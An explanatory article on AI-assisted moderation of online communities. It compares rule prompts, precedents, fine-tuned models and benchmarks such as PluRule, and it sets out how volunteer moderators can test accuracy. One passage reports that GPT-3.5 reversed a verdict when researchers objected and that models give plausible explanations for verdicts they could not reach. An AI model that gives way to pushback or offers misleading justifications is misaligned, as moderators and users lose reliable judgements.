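A new forum also can't easily tell which existing model will suit it. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, the best borrowed models for r/movies came from r/aww, which is devoted to cute pictures, and r/nba. They agreed with r/movies' moderators 80% of the time. The best borrowed models for r/askscience came from r/science and r/history, but they agreed with its moderators only 65% of the time. Similarity in size, description or rules rarely predicted which models would transfer well, so a forum would have to test several against its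 own decisions.

The system also has GPT-4o write a short explanation that gives the verdict, the experts' votes and phrases that might have caused the decision. All 120 explanations the researchers checked matched the record of votes. However, the experts provide only votes and confidence levels, so GPT-4o has to guess which phrases mattered. If it highlights "I'd guess", for example, those words may not be why the history expert voted for removal.

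### Putting the rules in the prompt

A builder can put a community's written rules and a comment in an existing model's prompt and ask whether the comment breaks any of the rules. This requires no training data, so the team can start the day it writes its rules. In an early large test, *Watch Your Language* (2023), Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric built 95 GPT-based moderators, each with one subreddit's rules, and compared their decisions with those of human moderators.

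*LLM-Mod* (2024), by Kolla, Salunkhe and colleagues, examined GPT-3.5's reasoning more closely, using 744 posts from nine subreddits. The model cleared 92.3% of the 600 compliant posts but caught only 43.1% of the 144 violations. It did well when the wording revealed the violation, as when a post in r/AskHistorians asked "what if" something had happened differently, but badly when it had to work out the author's position. For example, it passed a post in r/changemyview that described a friend's opinion, although the rules require people to post their own views.

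The compliant posts in the test were easier to judge than those in a real queue, because the researchers chose posts that were already popular. They wrote some of the violations themselves and had ChatGPT draft others, avoiding any that a keyword filter would catch. Asking the model to summarise the rules or define the key terms first didn't consistently help.

When told that a post broke a particular rule, GPT-3.5 could reliably point to the offending part. When the researchers objected to one of its verdicts on a joke, it reversed it. A model can therefore give a plausible reason for a verdict it couldn't have reached by itself, so a good explanation doesn't prove that a flag is right.

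More recent work suggests the level of detail in the rules matters. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. They gave the models Bluesky's short definitions of what to flag, then added the reasons behind the policy, detailed instructions with exceptions, or both. The detailed instructions roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

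Google's Gemini 3.5, given the full policy, scored 0.60 on 1,000 randomly chosen posts, and Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22. Only about 27 of those posts were violations, so a few different decisions would change these scores noticeably. The study also used a platform-wide policy and the researchers' judgements, so it doesn't show how well the models would follow a local rule as its moderators apply it.

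Still, the result supports putting exceptions in the prompt. If the history forum's prompt says only "Answers must not be speculative", that wording supports flagging a reply that contains "probably" and "I'd guess". The team could add: "Members may draw cautious conclusions from evidence they name. Remove guesses that rest on no evidence." The prompt would then give the model a basis for passing the reply, though the model may still require more or less evidence than the moderators do.

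Judging all 4,000 Bluesky posts with Gemini 3.5 cost between $26 and $49, depending on how much of the policy was in the prompt. At the higher price, a forum with 1,000 comments a day would pay about $12 a day, although short comments without images should cost less. A team with suitable hardware can avoid these fees by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download. One such model, Gemma 4, scored 0.52 on the random posts.

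Moderators who rent a model also have to accept its owner's updates. Zhan and colleagues found that average recall across the subreddits they studied fell from 55.7% to 44.7% between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o. A moderation team could lose a fifth of the violations it had been catching without changing its prompt.

### Models built to follow a supplied policy

Some developers have trained models to apply whatever policy the user provides. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) is an open-weight model that takes a written policy and a piece of content and judges the content against the policy. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* describes CoPE, a smaller model trained on different policies and the outcomes each would produce for a set of examples. One of its developers says this training makes it less influenced by preconceptions than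 leading general models.

A model used for community moderation should apply the community's own rules, because a general model's default standards for harassment or speculation may differ from them. But moderators can't assume that a model will do this just because its developer designed it to. Majumdar and colleagues tested Shieldstral, a safety model built to support different policies. The researchers considered only 2.7% of the random posts to be violations, but with Bluesky's policy in the prompt, Shieldstral flagged 34% of them. The general-purpose model it was based on flagged about 10%.

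Llama Guard, a safety model trained on its own fixed list of harms, was also hard to adapt to other rules. Giving it Bluesky's policy raised its F1 on random posts from 0.14 to 0.24, but the general model it was built on scored 0.44. The study didn't test gpt-oss-safeguard, so these results don't show how well it works. A team considering it should compare it with a general model given the same rules, using comments the moderators have already judged.

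### Asking which rule applies

In Samory and colleagues' ModQ, a much smaller model takes a comment and the community's full list of rules and identifies which rule, if any, the comment breaks. One version pairs the comment with each rule, scores every pair and picks the rule with the highest score. The other marks the part of the rules page that applies. Both versions give the moderator a specific local rule instead of a category like NormVio's "content".

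The researchers trained ModQ on data from Reddit and, separately, from Lemmy, a Reddit-like network on the Fediverse. Lemmy publishes its moderation logs, including the reasons for removals. The researchers could also retrieve each community's rules as they stood at the time, which avoids judging old decisions by newer rules. The Lemmy data contained about 19,000 removed comments and 21,500 that had stayed up, from 413 communities.

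A model can score well on such data by memorising that, say, rule 3 is usually the answer in a certain community. To discourage this, the researchers shuffled and renumbered the rules when training the version that marks text. They also left out a rule at random, sometimes the correct one.

ModQ was slightly better than NormVio at telling removed comments from acceptable ones on Lemmy. Its better version had F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.87, compared with 0.83 to 0.85 for NormVio. The researchers also tested the models on 20 communities and, separately, 20 rules that were left out of training. Every model did worse on these, but ModQ still did best in nearly all categories. It outperformed older methods and is a promising option for a new forum, but it may still not be accurate enough to use.

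ModQ's most common mistake was labeling violations as safe, particularly when they involved civility, formatting or the content of a post. The training data left out any removal whose stated reason didn't match a posted rule, so ModQ couldn't learn the unwritten norms that moderators enforce.

For the reply about the village, ModQ might pick the rule against speculation, so the moderator would at least know what to check. If the team added its exception to the rule's text, ModQ would receive that too. The tests measured whether ModQ found the right type of rule, so they don't show whether it would apply the exception correctly.

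ModQ needs little computing power. The researchers trained the better version in about five hours on an RTX 3060, a graphics card sold for home computers. Collecting the data is harder, and they withheld their Lemmy logs because publishing them could expose moderators and the targets of abuse to retaliation. Volunteers would probably need someone else to train the model, but could then supply their own rules.

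### Deciding by precedent

A community's earlier decisions, or precedents, can guide a model without any training. In the method proposed in *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025), a search first finds past comments similar to the new one. A person or an LLM then decides which are close enough to count as precedents, and the outcomes of those precedents determine the new decision.

The search compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For the reply about the village, it would probably find other comments about plague and abandoned settlements. One might be a removed comment that blamed plague without evidence. It covers the same topic but is a bad precedent, and the second step should reject it. A better precedent would be an answer that inferred a falling population from tax rolls and that moderators left up, because precedents like this can show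 the model an unwritten exception.

Chen and Zhang tested the method on three subreddits with up to 15 retrieved cases per comment. When an LLM used precedents instead of the written rules, its accuracy rose by 23.9 percentage points in r/Coronavirus and 32.9 in r/Games. Accuracy also rose by 10.6 points in r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, but that result was too uncertain to count as an improvement. Chen and Zhang suspect precedents helped less there because the moderators are lenient about ambiguous posts.

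Thirty-five members of these communities also made the decisions themselves. In r/Coronavirus and r/Games, showing people similar cases and letting them decide freely didn't clearly improve on giving them the rules. Accuracy in those two communities improved when the cases people had marked as precedents determined the outcome. In r/AmItheAsshole, people did better when they could decide freely. This evidence doesn't support making precedents binding in every community.

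The LLM comparison also changed both the guidance the model received and the number of judgements it made. The model gave one answer when it had the rules, but up to 15 separate judgements when it had precedents, which the method then combined. Each decision therefore takes more computation, and some of the improvement could come from combining several judgements. Because the precedents replaced the rules, the experiment also doesn't show what precedents add for a model that already has the rules.

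The mix of precedents also matters. Majumdar and colleagues gave models the most similar posts that Bluesky had moderated, plus some safe posts from organisations such as news outlets and universities, but the models flagged too many posts. Typical examples of each violation worked better. With them, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.59, almost the same as with the written policy, but at 2.7 times the cost.

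Mazzoni and Failla used posts from the same collection but retrieved the five most similar cases whether or not they were violations. Accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.7% for one of their models. The studies used different models, but the results probably differed because Majumdar and colleagues' close matches were all violations. The history forum should therefore include approved borderline replies among its precedents, or a model may treat every reply that resembles a violation as a violation.

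### Separating precedents from a shorter list of rules

In October 2026, Mazzoni and Failla tested what precedents add to written rules. They used two "System One Models", Jev and the open-source Laya. These models read text as an LLM does but choose an answer from a fixed list, with a probability, instead of writing one.

Retrieving precedents can change the test if they are also used to limit the model's possible answers. Suppose the history forum has ten rules, the five most similar cases involve only two of them, and the builder lets the model choose only among those two rules and "no rule broken". The model then can't pick any of the other eight rules, even when one of them is correct. Its accuracy may still rise because it has fewer wrong answers available, even if it learned nothing from the precedents.

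For a fair comparison, the model therefore judges each comment twice, once with the rules alone and once with the rules and five precedents. Both times, the possible answers are all ten rules and "no rule broken". Only the precedents differ, so they must account for any change in the average result.

The researchers gave an AI model one community's rules and tested it on PluRule, a benchmark of Reddit comment pairs in which one comment broke a named local rule, and on sentences labelled under Facebook's hate-speech policy. An answer counted as correct only if the model named the broken rule or correctly said that none was broken.

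| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and precedents | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| PluRule's test set, many communities | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate-speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Precedents raised Jev's accuracy by 12.35, 5.20 and 22.20 percentage points. In the six large communities, Jev named the right rule for 62.3% of violations with precedents, up from 37.1% without them, and its accuracy on acceptable comments barely fell. Gains in these communities were similar in a separate check that took precedents only from the training data. Laya gained little or nothing from precedents on Reddit, so adding them does not guarantee improvement.

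Shortening the list of rules, by contrast, raised Jev's overall accuracy but made it worse at identifying violations. On PluRule's test set, the researchers gave Jev no precedents but removed any rule that didn't appear in the community's training cases. Its accuracy rose from 48.4% to 54.7%, slightly higher than with precedents and the full list, mainly because it answered "no rule broken" more often, which is correct for half the comments. But it named the right rule for only 24.1% of violations, down from 35.3%. With precedents and the full list, it named the right rule for 43.9%, so a team that looked only at overall accuracy would have picked the version that missed more violations.

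Even Jev's improved result on the test set isn't good, since always answering "no rule broken" would score 50%. The result is weaker still for rules that require evidence, like the one in the history example. PluRule's test set contains 46 pairs of comments involving such rules. With a longer version of the prompt, Jev got 54.3% of these comments right using the rules alone and 55.4% with precedents, a difference of one comment. The sample is small, but the history forum has little reason to expect that five similar cases will teach a model to tell inference from speculation.

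### Matching the method to the community

Most volunteer teams should start by putting their rules and exceptions in the prompt, because they don't need past decisions to do this and can edit the text themselves. Precedents are worth trying once a team has several hundred reliable decisions. The six large communities in Mazzoni and Failla's test had between 687 and 1,583 pairs of comments each. Fine-tuning makes sense mainly for a large community with stable rules and someone willing to maintain the model.

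None of these studies compares all the methods on the same communities, so the matches below are judgements based on what each method needs and where it failed.

| Method | Community size | Past decisions | Rate of rule change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers trained on many communities, such as Crossmod | Any, for common abuse such as slurs | None of its own | Slow; the classifiers don't read local rules |
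| Borrowed experts, as in MoMoE | New or small, if a suitable expert exists | A few hundred, to choose and test the experts | Slow; the experts reflect other communities' decisions |
| Rules in the prompt | Any | None to start, but some for testing | Fast; the team edits the prompt |
| ModQ | Small or medium, if someone else can train the model | None of its own, but tens of thousands from elsewhere | Fast, if new rules resemble those in the training data |
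| Rules in the prompt plus precedents | Medium or large | Several hundred, including approvals | Moderate; the team must retire outdated cases |
| A small model fine-tuned for one community | Large | About 8,000, half of them removals | Slow; a major change means new training |

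## Testing the model against the community's own decisions

Any of these methods can produce a model that does well in a quick trial without enforcing the community's rules. Suppose the history forum's moderators test their model on ten insults and ten well-sourced answers, and it flags all the insults and passes all the answers. A model that had never seen the forum's rules would probably do the same, because most communities object to insults, so the trial shows only that their model can recognise rudeness.

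A better test includes polite comments that break the forum's rules and blunt comments that follow them. For example, a friendly guess with no evidence breaks the rule against speculation, but the forum allows "You misread the tithe records, so your date is wrong." A model that approves the guess and flags the correction is judging tone rather than applying the forum's rules.

### Detecting rudeness

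Models from 2025 were already good at recognising rudeness. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven on English text posts from Bluesky. Three were open-weight models small enough to run on one graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The other four were proprietary, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers gave each model Bluesky's one-sentence definition of rudeness, intolerance or threats and asked whether a post met it.

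The main scores come from posts on which Bluesky's moderation service and two human annotators all agreed. The open-weight models caught 81% to 97% of the violations, and the proprietary models caught 72% to 98%. The open-weight models correctly passed 91% to 100% of the acceptable posts, compared with 93% to 99% for the proprietary models. A volunteer team can therefore probably detect rudeness by running an open-weight model on its own hardware, without sending members' comments to a company.

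These scores leave out the posts that people disagreed about, which are likely to be the hardest. On all the posts in the rudeness test, the models agreed with Bluesky's service 84% to 91% of the time, while the human judges agreed with one another 83% to 92%of the time.

Content filters also affected the proprietary models' results. When the researchers sent GPT-5 the roughly 1,300 posts in the rudeness test, Microsoft's filter blocked 136 of them, and the researchers counted every block as a flag. A team that rents a model should check how often a filter blocks comments, because a block doesn't show whether the comment breaks the community's rules.

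### Checking that the verdict depends on the rule

Testers can check whether a model is using a rule at all by giving it the same text with two different rules. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) did this in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* with four models and three rules, which covered offensive wording, harmful intent, and usable instructions for causing harm.

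In one example, someone asks how to kill a person and get away with it. The question shows harmful intent but contains no instructions, so a model should flag it under the intent rule but not under the instructions rule. Llama 3.1 flagged it under both.

The researchers looked at texts from four datasets for which the intent and instructions rules called for different verdicts. GPT-5.2 got both verdicts right for 17% to 53% of these texts, depending on the dataset, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 7% to 47%. Ordinary accuracy scores can hide this failure, because a model that gives the same answer under both rules is still right about one of them.

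The percentages are approximate because the researchers set the correct verdicts by applying fixed thresholds to another AI model's ratings. Five people checked 200 examples, and their majority view matched those verdicts 82% to 98% of the time, depending on the rule. The researchers also used general safety rules, and a model might do better or worse with a community's own.

### PluRule's test of local rules

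*PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, May 2026) tested models directly on local rules. Its benchmark contains 13,371 violations of 2,885 rules from 1,989 Reddit communities, in nine languages. The researchers paired each violation with a comment from the same discussion that no moderator had acted on, and treated that comment as compliant.

The model judges the two comments separately. It receives the community's description and rules, then chooses the broken rule or "No rules broken" from a shuffled list. Half of the comments are compliant, so a model that never flags anything scores 50%.

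GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, scored about 58%. It scored 55.0% when it saw only the comment, the rules and the community's description. Adding the earlier discussion raised this by 1.2 percentage points, the original post by another 1.1, and labels showing which anonymous member wrote what by 0.4. Images didn't help.

Moderators often leave the review queue for context, but much of what they look for, such as a member's history or a colleague's earlier decision, isn't in PluRule. Other kinds of context might therefore help more.

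Mazzoni and Failla tested Jev in October 2026. It scored 56.4% when given all the rules, five precedents and a longer prompt than in their main comparison. Replacing the written rules with precedents and shortening the list of answers raised its score to 58.9%, but again made it worse at naming the broken rule. Majumdar and colleagues had already tried GPT-5.6 on Bluesky posts in September, but neither study tested it, so 58% may not be the limit of what current models can do.

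Scores varied widely between types of rule:

| Type of rule | GPT-5.2, May 2026 | Jev with rules and precedents, October 2026 | Pairs of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civility | 69% | 65.3% | 467 |
| Self-promotion | 63% | 61.3% | 385 |
| Evidence | 47% | 55.4% | 46 |
| Relevance | 44% | 45.5% | 33 |
| Low effort | 43% | 38.1% | 21 |
| Location | 30% | 40.0% | 25 |

Kachwala and colleagues conclude that models can enforce universal norms but struggle with rules that depend on the community. The scores for civility and self-promotion support this, since those are the most widespread types of rule in the data. Across all types, though, the link between how widespread a rule was and how well models enforced it was weak, and statistically significant for only one model.

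Some of the low scores also come from very few comments. The low-effort category has 21 pairs, or 42 comments, so GPT-5.2's true accuracy on it could plausibly be from 28% to 58%. That range includes the 50% a program would get by never flagging anything. The civility score is based on more than 900 comments and is accurate to within about three points.

One of the benchmark's examples shows how a model can recognise rudeness and still miss the local rule. Members of r/santamonica were discussing a lawsuit over a hotel's redevelopment, and one argued that hotels bring in customers and tax revenue. Another replied, "You must work for Dell", accused Dell of avoiding taxes on the hotel, and called him a "right wing a-hole".

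The moderator cited the community's rule against calling people paid shills just because they disagree. GPT-5.2 instead chose the rule about respecting other members, and gave the "a-hole" remark as its reason. But that insult was about Dell. The commenter also said the other member must be working for him, which the model's explanation didn't mention.

PluRule counts this answer as a complete miss. The flag would still have been useful in a review queue, because a moderator would have looked at the comment and seen the problem. But an automatic removal notice based on the same answer would have given the commenter the wrong reason.

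### What the benchmark's labels can't show

PluRule's labels come from comments in which moderators publicly explained a violation. The researchers used AI models to match each explanation to one of the community's rules. Three of the researchers then checked 100 explanations by hand and found that 96% of the matches were right. They judged the moderators' explanations rather than the original comments, so this check doesn't show how well a person would do on the task.

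The "compliant" labels are less reliable, because moderators may never have seen those comments. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) estimated that 4.28% of comments in 97 of Reddit's most popular communities broke widely accepted norms in 2020–21. Moderators removed only about one in ten of these.

The share of overlooked violations in PluRule may be higher because its compliant comments come from discussions where someone else had already broken a rule, and because the researchers favoured comments with low vote scores. Similarly, when Majumdar and colleagues examined unmoderated Bluesky posts that closely resembled moderated ones, they judged 34.6% to be violations.

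PluRule also applies newer rules to old comments, as Kim and colleagues' test probably did. PluRule's comments date from before March 2023 and its rules from November 2025, so a model can lose a point for correctly applying a rule that didn't exist when a member wrote the comment.

The benchmark leaves out removals that moderators never explained. Kachwala and colleagues think this skews it towards milder violations, because moderators often remove serious ones without comment. A model might therefore catch a larger share of violations in a real queue, where more of them are obvious.

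Because of these errors, even a perfect model couldn't score 100%. Suppose 10% of the comments labelled compliant broke a rule and 4% of the violations have the wrong rule attached. A perfect model would then score 90% on the compliant half of the test and 96% on the other half, or 93% overall. For its score to fall to 58%, about 80% of the comments labelled compliant would have to be violations, which isn't plausible. These labelling errors therefore explain only a small part of GPT-5.2's poor result.

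### How many flags would be wrong

A balanced test makes a model look more useful than it would be in a real community, where most comments are acceptable. If the history forum receives 1,000 comments and 50 break a rule, the violation rate is 5%, slightly above the rate Park and colleagues estimated.

With the full context, GPT-5.2 named the right rule for 42.6% of PluRule's violations and cleared 72.7% of the compliant comments. At the same rates, the forum would get:

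50 × 0.426 ≈ 21 violations correctly named

950 × (1 − 0.727) ≈ 259 false alarms

The model might also flag some of the other 29 violations under the wrong rule, as it did in r/santamonica. Even if it flagged all of them, only 50 of its 309 flags, or 16%, would be for real violations. The moderators would have to read about six flagged comments to find each violation.

If half of the 1,000 comments were violations, as in PluRule, the same model would name 213 correctly and raise 137 false alarms. At least 61% of the comments it flagged would be real violations.

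A team can do this calculation for any model with the formula for precision:

precision = v × r / (v × r + (1 − v) × f)

Here v is the share of comments that are violations, r is the share of violations that the model flags, and f is the share of acceptable comments that it wrongly flags. In the six large communities that Mazzoni and Failla studied, Jev with all the rules and precedents flagged 74.4% of the violations and 32.2% of the acceptable comments. Half the comments in that test were violations, and Jev's precision was 70%. If only 5% were violations, its precision would be 11%.

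These estimates are probably too pessimistic for everyday moderation. PluRule's compliant comments are hard cases by design, since each one comes from the same discussion as a violation. A real forum also gets plenty of thank-yous and simple follow-up questions, which a model should rarely flag.

Majumdar and colleagues' sample of 1,000 random Bluesky posts, 2.7% of which were violations, gives a better idea of everyday false alarms, although the violations are of a platform-wide policy rather than a community's own rules. GPT-5.6's precision was 0.87 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated but 0.31 on the random ones. Gemini 3.5's precision fell from 0.88 to 0.55.

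Even so, these figures imply that GPT-5.6 wrongly flagged only about 35 of the 973 acceptable posts, and Gemini 3.5 about 15. At GPT-5.6's rate, the history forum's 950 acceptable comments would produce 34 false alarms instead of 259. The forum would need to test a random sample of its comments to learn which figure is closer to its actual number of false alarms.

When violations are very rare, even a low error rate produces an unmanageable queue. Chou and colleagues collected 4.3 million text posts, and Bluesky's service had labelled 26 of them rude. In their rudeness test, the models wrongly flagged between 4% and 9% of acceptable posts. If nearly all of the 4.3 million posts were acceptable, a 4% error rate would produce more than 170,000 false alarms.

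### How often moderators disagree

A model's answer can differ from the moderation log without being wrong, because another moderator on the same team might have given the model's answer.

*Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found only two studies that had measured how often moderators disagree. In both, moderators reviewed old comments from a large discussion subreddit. When two moderators judged the same comment, they disagreed 13% of the time in one study and 23% in the other. (*Venire*'s introduction gives the lower figure as 16%.) Moderators' judgements differed from what had actually happened to the comments in 26% and 28% of cases. Part of this larger gap may come from comments that stayed up only because no moderator saw them.

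A model that matches the log 74% of the time may therefore perform about as well as a moderator. The samples were small, with 134 and 222 comments judged twice, so a team should measure its own rate.

Disagreement among moderators also limits how well any model can score, although a good model can do better than an individual moderator. Suppose two moderators picked at random disagree on 23% of comments. This could happen if 46% of the comments divided the team evenly and everyone agreed about the rest. On average, a model could correctly predict at most half of the decisions on the evenly divided comments, so the best possible score would be 77%.

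The same 23% disagreement rate could also arise if every comment split the team about 87 to 13. A model that always predicted the majority's decision would then score 87%. Real teams fall somewhere between these extremes, so the ceiling is between 77% and 87%. If moderators disagree 13% of the time, the ceiling is between 87% and 93%. These ranges assume that each comment goes to a random moderator.

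These limits apply to the choice between removing a comment and leaving it up. Moderators who agree on a removal may still cite different rules, so the highest achievable score on PluRule could be lower. It could also be higher, because the removals that moderators explain in public may be clearer cases. Without a human score on the task, nobody can tell how much of the gap between 58% and 100% a better model could close.

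### A test that volunteers could run

PluRule's test set has 2,834 pairs of comments from 1,989 communities, an average of fewer than two pairs per community. Its scores therefore can't show how well a model will perform on the history forum, so the forum needs its own test. The samples below adapt the four kinds of sample that Majumdar and colleagues used on Bluesky. The sample sizes are suggestions.

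| Sample | Number of comments | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random recent comments | 400 | How common violations are, and how often the model flags acceptable comments |
| Removed comments | 30 for each important rule | How many violations the model catches, and whether it names the right rule |
| Reported comments that a moderator approved | 100 | False alarms on borderline comments |
| Unmoderated comments that resemble violations | 50 | Whether the model finds violations that the team missed |

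With eight important rules, this comes to 790 comments. If two moderators judge every comment and each judgment takes 20 seconds, the work takes about nine hours in total, or less than two hours each for a team of five.

The samples for individual rules give only rough estimates. If the model catches 21 of 30 violations, or 70%, its true rate could be from about 54% to 86%. That is precise enough to tell a rule the model handles well from one it handles badly, but not to choose between two similar models. For a rule with six recorded removals, the team should report a count, such as "four of six", instead of a percentage.

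The team should use only comments posted since the rules last changed. None of them may appear in the model's prompt, precedents or training data. It also helps to divide the comments in half at the start, use one half while improving the prompt, and save the other for a final test. Otherwise the prompt may work only on the comments used to improve it.

Two moderators should then judge each comment without seeing the log, the model's answer or each other's answers. They pick the rule the comment breaks or "no rule broken", as the model does. The team should base the main score on the comments where the moderators agree and report the disputed ones separately, since leaving them out would make the model look better than it is.

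A spreadsheet is enough for this, though Koshy and colleagues describe a tool that helps communities build such test sets and requests more opinions on comments people disagree about. Wikipedia's editors have used a system called Wiki Labels to label examples for AI models.

The next check uses Zhang and colleagues' idea of changing the rule. The moderators take 20 comments that break only the rule against speculation, delete that rule from the prompt and run the model again. It should now answer "no rule broken" for each comment. If it still flags most of them under some other rule, it isn't following the list of rules in the prompt.

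After that, the team can run the model on old posts, without letting it remove or report anything. Two ordinary weeks and one week with a heated argument would make a good trial. The team should give the model the comments in the order members posted them, with only what was visible at the time, because later replies may reveal that a comment caused trouble. Moderators then read the flagged comments, or a random 200 if there are too many, along with a sample of those it did not flag. The trial shows how many flags to expect each day. It may also reveal problems that scattered samples miss, such as a model that flags half of a weekly joke thread.

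Lemmy communities can run this test on their public moderation logs. WhatsApp administrators have no comparable log, so they would need messages that members agree to share, or invented ones. Invented messages can show whether a model understands a rule, but not how often it would wrongly flag real conversation.

The team should count errors separately for each rule. Suppose the model catches 27 of 30 insults but only 6 of 30 speculative answers. Its combined score is 55%, which is far from its score on either rule. The history forum could reasonably use this model to find insults, but not to enforce its rule against speculation, which matters most to the forum.

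Errors may also affect some members more than others. Mazzoni and Failla cite earlier research in which toxicity classifiers gave disproportionate scores to dialect and to language about identity. Majumdar and colleagues didn't test newer models for this bias, so a team can't assume it has gone away.

Moderators can check for some kinds of bias in the model without collecting personal information. They can write pairs of comments that differ only in a phrase such as "as a Muslim" or "as a Londoner", and see whether the model's verdict changes. They can also compare its verdicts on newcomers and regulars, or on comments in different languages, using information already visible in the community.

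For these comparisons, the team should measure the share of each group's acceptable comments that the model flags. Comparing total flags would be misleading because newcomers may break more rules. Suppose the model wrongly flags 12 of 100 acceptable comments by newcomers and 6 of 300 by regulars. The rate is 12% for newcomers and 2% for regulars, but the overall rate of 4.5% hides this difference. If the random sample contains too few comments by newcomers to show such a difference, the team should add more before relying on the result.

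## Choosing what the AI may do, from advice to removal

A model as accurate as GPT-5.6 was on ordinary Bluesky posts would wrongly flag about 34 of the 950 acceptable comments the history forum gets each day. The harm depends on what the model may do with a flag. If it only warns authors before they post, 34 people read a message they didn't need, but if it removes comments by itself, 34 acceptable comments disappear and the moderators may never hear about most of them.

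A team can therefore use a fairly inaccurate model if it gives the model little power. The table lists six things an AI could do, roughly in order of power.

| What the AI does | Who bears a mistake | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Advises a member who is still writing | The member, who may spoil or abandon a good post | The member ignores the advice and posts anyway |
| Orders the review queue | People whose items end up near the bottom | A moderator re-sorts the queue or reaches the end of it |
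| Adds context to an item | The moderator, then the author if the context misleads | The moderator opens the original discussion |
| Suggests a decision | The author, if the moderator follows a bad suggestion | A moderator reverses the decision, if anyone notices |
| Holds content for review | The author, who waits while nobody can reply | A moderator releases it, though the discussion may be over |
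| Removes content | The author and everyone who would have read it | The author has to notice and appeal |

### Advising members before they post

Reddit's Post Guidance feature checks a post while its author writes it. In r/AskReddit, every title must end with a question mark. The moderators enter a pattern, `\?$`, which matches a question mark at the end of a line, and a message to show when the title doesn't match. If someone types "Tell me what is your favorite dish!", the message appears and Reddit won't accept the post until the author fixes the title. The check runs again whenever the author edits the text. Moderators can also show the message without blocking the post.

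*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) reports a 63-day test of the feature in 33 subreddits. Two of the four researchers worked for Reddit. The subreddits had volunteered, and each had written at least two rules. Anyone who opened the new-post form in one of them on a desktop computer between 24 July and 28 August 2023 joined the experiment, except users of Reddit's old interface. The software randomly gave Post Guidance to half of these 97,616 people, and the researchers followed each person for 28 days.

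| | Without Post Guidance | With Post Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48,793 | 48,823 |
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts that stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 |

People with Post Guidance submitted 13% fewer posts, but more of their posts survived. The estimated increase was 5.8%, slightly more than the raw counts imply, with a plausible range from 0.6% to 11.2%. About 8,200 fewer posts were removed. The paper's main text defines a surviving post as one still up after 72 hours, but its list of measures uses 24 hours.

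This saved moderators some work, since they often have to check items that AutoModerator removes or other members report. AutoModerator removed 34.9% fewer items from people with Post Guidance, and other members reported their posts 9.4% less often. But the number of items moderators removed themselves didn't clearly change. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that some people used the messages to get around the rules, for instance by adding punctuation to a forbidden word so AutoModerator would miss it. Among people who submitted a post, those with Post Guidance had 17.7% more removals by moderators. That comparison is weaker than the main results because Post Guidance also affected who submitted anything.

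Posts by people with Post Guidance received 28.6% more comments and 36.1% more upvotes, although both estimates are imprecise. The increase in upvotes could be anywhere from 10% to 68%. These posts also competed for attention with posts by people who didn't have the feature, so the gains would probably shrink if everyone had it.

The researchers found no increase in participation, although they had expected people to take part more after posting successfully. The number of days on which people visited, voted or contributed fell by 1% to 2%, which could be due to chance. Post Guidance worked about equally well for newcomers and regulars. A team could reasonably adopt it to reduce removals, but this experiment gives no reason to expect a more active community.

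It also doesn't show how many good posts the feature prevented. Some of the roughly 7,000 missing submissions were probably spam or broke the rules, but others may have been good questions whose authors gave up. An abandoned draft never reaches the review queue, so a moderator can't approve it. Blocking a draft is therefore much closer to removing a post than to giving advice, although blocking and advice both happen before publication.

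This matters more if an AI replaces the patterns. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a language model could extend Post Guidance to rules such as "Be kind", but they warn that moderators would lose some of their precise control. It is easy to work out why a pattern like `\?$`, which checks for a question mark at the end of a title, blocked a post, but harder to work out why a model did. If the history forum's model flags an answer as speculative, it should show the author which sentence caused the warning and let the author post anyway.

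A community can also advise everyone in advance without checking what they write. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) reports an experiment with the moderators of r/science, which then had 13.5 million subscribers. For 29 days, a bot pinned the rules to the top of some discussions, chosen at random from 2,190. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the message said that r/science had 1,200 moderators and warned that they would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice. The moderators changed the subreddit's code to hide the message from themselves, so that it couldn't affect how strictly they judged comments.

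Pinning the rules raised the chance that a newcomer's comment would comply by about 8 percentage points, from 52.5%. It also increased the number of newcomer comments by 70% on average, so it may have created more work for moderators. They would remove about 48 of 100 newcomer comments without the pinned rules, compared with about 66 of 170 with them.

A preliminary analysis by Matias (2016), whose estimates later changed somewhat, supports this concern. Pinned rules increased removals by 36.1% in ordinary discussions. Pinned rules reduced newcomer comments by 65.5% in question-and-answer sessions with scientists, where the pinned message was longer and gave different instructions. The analysis covered only 24 of these sessions, but the difference is large enough that a team should test its own wording before pinning it everywhere.

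General appeals to behave well may be less effective than specific rules. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) showed 4,081 people a simulated newsfeed with one of seven messages, such as a reminder of social norms or an appeal to empathy. None of the messages significantly changed how people engaged with harmful content. A simulated newsfeed differs from a real community in many ways, but a team that wants to advise community members has better evidence for stating specific local rules.

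### Ordering the queue and adding context

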